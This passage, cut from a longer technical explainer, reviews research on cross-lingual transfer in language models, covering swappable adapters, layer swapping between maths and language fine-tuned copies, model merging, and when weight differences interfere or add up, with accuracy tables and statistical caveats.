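1. Train an English adapter and a Swahili adapter on unlabelled text in each language, by hiding words and having the model predict them.
2. Place a new task adapter on top of the English adapter, and train only the task adapter on the labelled English examples.
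3. Replace the English adapter with the Swahili one, keep the task adapter, and run the model on Swahili text.

This is fairly literal recombination, because the task adapter now works with a language adapter it wasn't trained with. That mismatch is also a weakness. *Cross-Lingual Transfer with Target Language-Ready Task Adapters* (2023) describes an alternative called BAD-X, which trains one language adapter on both languages together and keeps it in place when the input changes from English to Swahili. But that adapter works only for that pair of languages.

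MAD-X also needs an adapter for every language. *Efficient Test Time Adapter Ensembling for Low-resource Language Varieties* (2021) reports that the public collection of adapters then covered only about 50 languages, and that the approach was especially brittle for regional varieties without their own adapter.

Adapters are good evidence that a model can work with its language and task abilities in separate parts that can be swapped. They provide little evidence about where an ordinary model stores these abilities, because the researchers created the parts and decided what each would learn.

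### Replacing the outer layers of a maths model

Layer swapping depends on finding an existing division between abilities in a model's weights. In *Layer Swapping for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer in Large Language Models*, Bandarkar, Muller and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on English maths problems and another on general instructions in a language such as Swahili. Fine-tuning on a language mostly changed attention weights in the first and last few layers, whereas fine-tuning on maths left the first half of the model largely unchanged.

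The researchers then reset the first five and last two layers of the maths copy to their original weights, and the copy kept its improvement. This gave them the idea of putting the Swahili copy's layers there instead. They also tried blending the layers at the boundary, which made no significant difference.

The table gives average accuracy on school maths problems in each language. The "Averaged weights" column is for a model made by averaging the weights of the two fine-tuned copies.

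| Language | Original model | Language copy | Maths copy | Averaged weights | Swapped layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 24.8% | 24.7% | 29.5% | 29.3% | 32.4% |
| Telugu | 12.0% | 20.0% | 20.1% | 20.9% | 22.7% |
| Bengali | 29.2% | 33.5% | 38.3% | 36.8% | 37.1% |
| Japanese | 33.6% | 35.9% | 42.7% | 38.7% | 38.5% |

Swapping beat both copies in Swahili and Telugu. In Bengali it beat them only after the researchers tuned the number of layers, and in Japanese the maths copy stayed ahead even after tuning. Bandarkar and colleagues suggest that their Japanese copy was weak, and that maths carries over to Japanese more easily because the original model was already better at the language.

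The gains are small for a test of this size. The individual scores are consistent with 250 questions per language, which would give a standard error of about three points on a score near 32%. Averaging over nine combinations of copies smooths out differences between training runs, but it doesn't reduce the error from the choice of questions, because all nine were tested on the same ones. Training one model on Swahili and maths together gave 32.1%, about the same as the swap.

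The swap shows that the maths improvement survives without a few outer layers, but not that maths is stored in a compact middle section of the model and language at the ends. The "middle" here is 25 of the 32 layers. When Bandarkar and colleagues instead tried to keep only the largest changes from maths training, they had to keep more than 70–80% of the parameters to preserve the improvement.

### Later swaps and their failures

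Bandarkar and Peng (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Model Merging for Cross-Lingual Transfer in LLMs*, repeated the method using four models and three languages (Bengali, Swahili and Telugu). Average accuracy was 19.0% for the original models, 20.4% after training on a mixture of the two datasets, and 21.5% after swapping. The advantage over mixing was statistically significant but only about one percentage point.

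They conclude that the parameters that matter most for maths and for languages are "distinctly non-overlapping". In their main test, they froze some layers during maths training and then measured accuracy on English problems. Accuracy was 78.4% before training and 80.1% after training every layer. Training only the middle layers gave 79.8%, and training only the outer layers gave 78.2%. This is what one would expect if the middle layers matter more, but even training every layer raised accuracy by only 1.7 points.

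The test also covers only the improvement from fine-tuning. The models could already solve 78% of the English problems using weights from their earlier training, and the test did not move those weights. Fine-tuning might mostly make a model apply what it already knows more consistently. If so, the weight difference could bring out an ability stored elsewhere, much as a function vector selects a procedure.

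*MERGE³* (2025) reports larger gains from merging an English maths model with versions of Mistral 7B fine-tuned for other languages. The merged models beat both of the models they were made from by 10–20% on translated maths problems. The method searches for good merging proportions, so the gain might have come from fitting the test data. As a control, the researchers merged the Italian model with itself, which brought no improvement. However, answers counted only if they were in the target language, so an English maths model would lose points for right answers in English. Some of the gain may therefore come from changing the language of the answer.

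The largest experiment of this kind uses models that write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap* (2026), Lasbordes, Chatelain and Seddah fine-tuned copies of Qwen3 8B to reason in one of six languages, using about ten billion training tokens for each. For every language except English, they also trained a copy that read the question in that language but reasoned in English. Reasoning in English worked slightly better. They then replaced ten middle layers (eight for Chinese) of each native-language copy with those of the English copy. The table shows average accuracy on tests of maths, science, general knowledge and code.

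| Language | Reasons in that language | After the swap | Reasons in English | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 72.4% | 74.7% | 75.0% | 89% |
| German | 72.6% | 75.2% | 75.7% | 83% |
| Spanish | 72.4% | 74.8% | 74.3% | 125% |
| Swahili | 67.0% | 69.1% | 70.5% | 60% |
| Chinese | 70.8% | 71.6% | 73.9% | 27% |

The swapped models still reasoned in their own language almost all the time, and they closed most of the gap in four of the five languages. The Spanish figure exceeds 100% because the swapped model scored higher than the one that reasoned in English, though the original gap was under two points.

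The results depended on which layers were swapped. When the replacement extended past layer 22 of the French copy, the model stopped reasoning in French. In the Chinese copy, replacing the same layers that worked for French made about 60% of the reasoning switch to English partway through, so the replacement had to stop two layers earlier. *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026), which combines safety training in English with training in other languages, also needed different boundaries for different models. It took the bottom eight and top four layers from the language copy in Llama 3.1 8B, but the bottom four and top eight in Qwen3 8B. The change from language-specific to shared processing seems to be gradual and to happen at a depth that depends on the model and the language.

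Replacing the English layers with German or Chinese ones removed the improvement in French. This result is compatible with a reasoning core that all languages share, because the German copy was no better than the French one overall, so interchangeable middle layers would have produced the same result. The English copy probably differed in being better at reasoning, since it scored 77% on English questions.

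Lasbordes and colleagues give more direct evidence of sharing. The weight differences for the six languages had an average cosine similarity of about 0.6 in layers 13 to 22, compared with much lower values at both ends of the model. They also report that a single direction accounts for 65–74% of the variation among the six, but this adds little because six equally long vectors with a cosine of 0.6 between every pair would give 67%.

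### Interference between weight differences

Two weight differences interfere when combining them damages what either one does alone. Suppose maths training changes three weights by (0.4, −0.3, 0) and Swahili training changes them by (0, 0.3, 0.2). The sum is (0.4, 0, 0.2), where the changes to the middle weight have cancelled, so each ability loses whatever that change contributed. Averaging the two copies gives (0.2, 0, 0.1), which also halves the changes that didn't conflict. This halving may partly explain why averaged models usually scored between the maths copy and the language copy.

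Swapping whole layers avoids this, because each layer comes from one copy or the other. TIES, a more selective method, drops small changes and resolves conflicts in sign before merging, but in Swahili it scored 29.5%, no better than plain averaging. Bandarkar and colleagues suggest that editing individual weights breaks up transformations that depend on a whole matrix. *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* (2025) addresses the problem during fine-tuning by restricting which weights each task may change.

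Interference also grows with the number of tasks. In Ilharco and colleagues' experiments on image classification, adding two weight differences kept an average of 98.9% of the accuracy of separately fine-tuned models, and adding all eight kept 91.2%. They found that the weight differences for unrelated tasks were close to orthogonal and speculate that this is why adding them works.

Orthogonal changes can involve the same weights. In a model with two weights, w₁ and w₂, one task might depend on w₁ + w₂ and the other on w₁ − w₂. Changing the weights by (1, 1) raises the first quantity by 2 and leaves the second unchanged, while changing them by (1, −1) raises the second by 2 and leaves the first unchanged. Adding both changes gives (2, 0), which raises both quantities by 2. The two changes don't interfere with each other, even though neither task has its own separate weights.

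Storing abilities in separate weights doesn't guarantee that the effects of changing them will add up, either. Suppose the output is w₁ × w₂ and both weights start at 1. Raising either weight to 2 increases the output by 1, but raising both increases it by 3, not 2. The layers of a transformer interact in a similar way, because each one processes what the earlier ones have produced.

What successful recombination does show is approximate additivity: the effect of two changes together is close to the sum of their separate effects. With f for what the model computes,

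f(θ + τ₁ + τ₂) − f(θ) ≈ [f(θ + τ₁) − f(θ)] + [f(θ + τ₂) − f(θ)]

*On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024) found that, in fine-tuned models, the internal features of a model with two weight differences were close to a sum of the features of two models, each with one of the differences. It remained unclear why summed features should let one model do both tasks.

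Additivity is more likely when the changes are small, since almost any smooth function is nearly linear over a short distance. Ilharco and colleagues found that higher learning rates, which change the weights in larger steps, hurt merged models more than individual ones. Bandarkar and colleagues suspect that their copies combined so easily because the fine-tuning was short. But small changes can't be the full explanation. When *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023) replaced image models with linear approximations, the accuracy from summing weight differences fell considerably, so the nonlinear part of the model was contributing too.

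Bandarkar and Peng found that layer swapping worked better when they also trained the layers they would later discard. In ordinary layer swapping, researchers train every layer of both copies, then discard the outer layers of the maths copy and the middle layers of the language copy. Average accuracy was 21.5% with this method and 20.4% when the layers to be discarded were frozen during training. If the two abilities were stored in different layers and their effects were additive, one might expect freezing to do no harm, or even to help by confining each ability to its own layers. Bandarkar and Peng think that the discarded changes help training find better values for the weights that remain.
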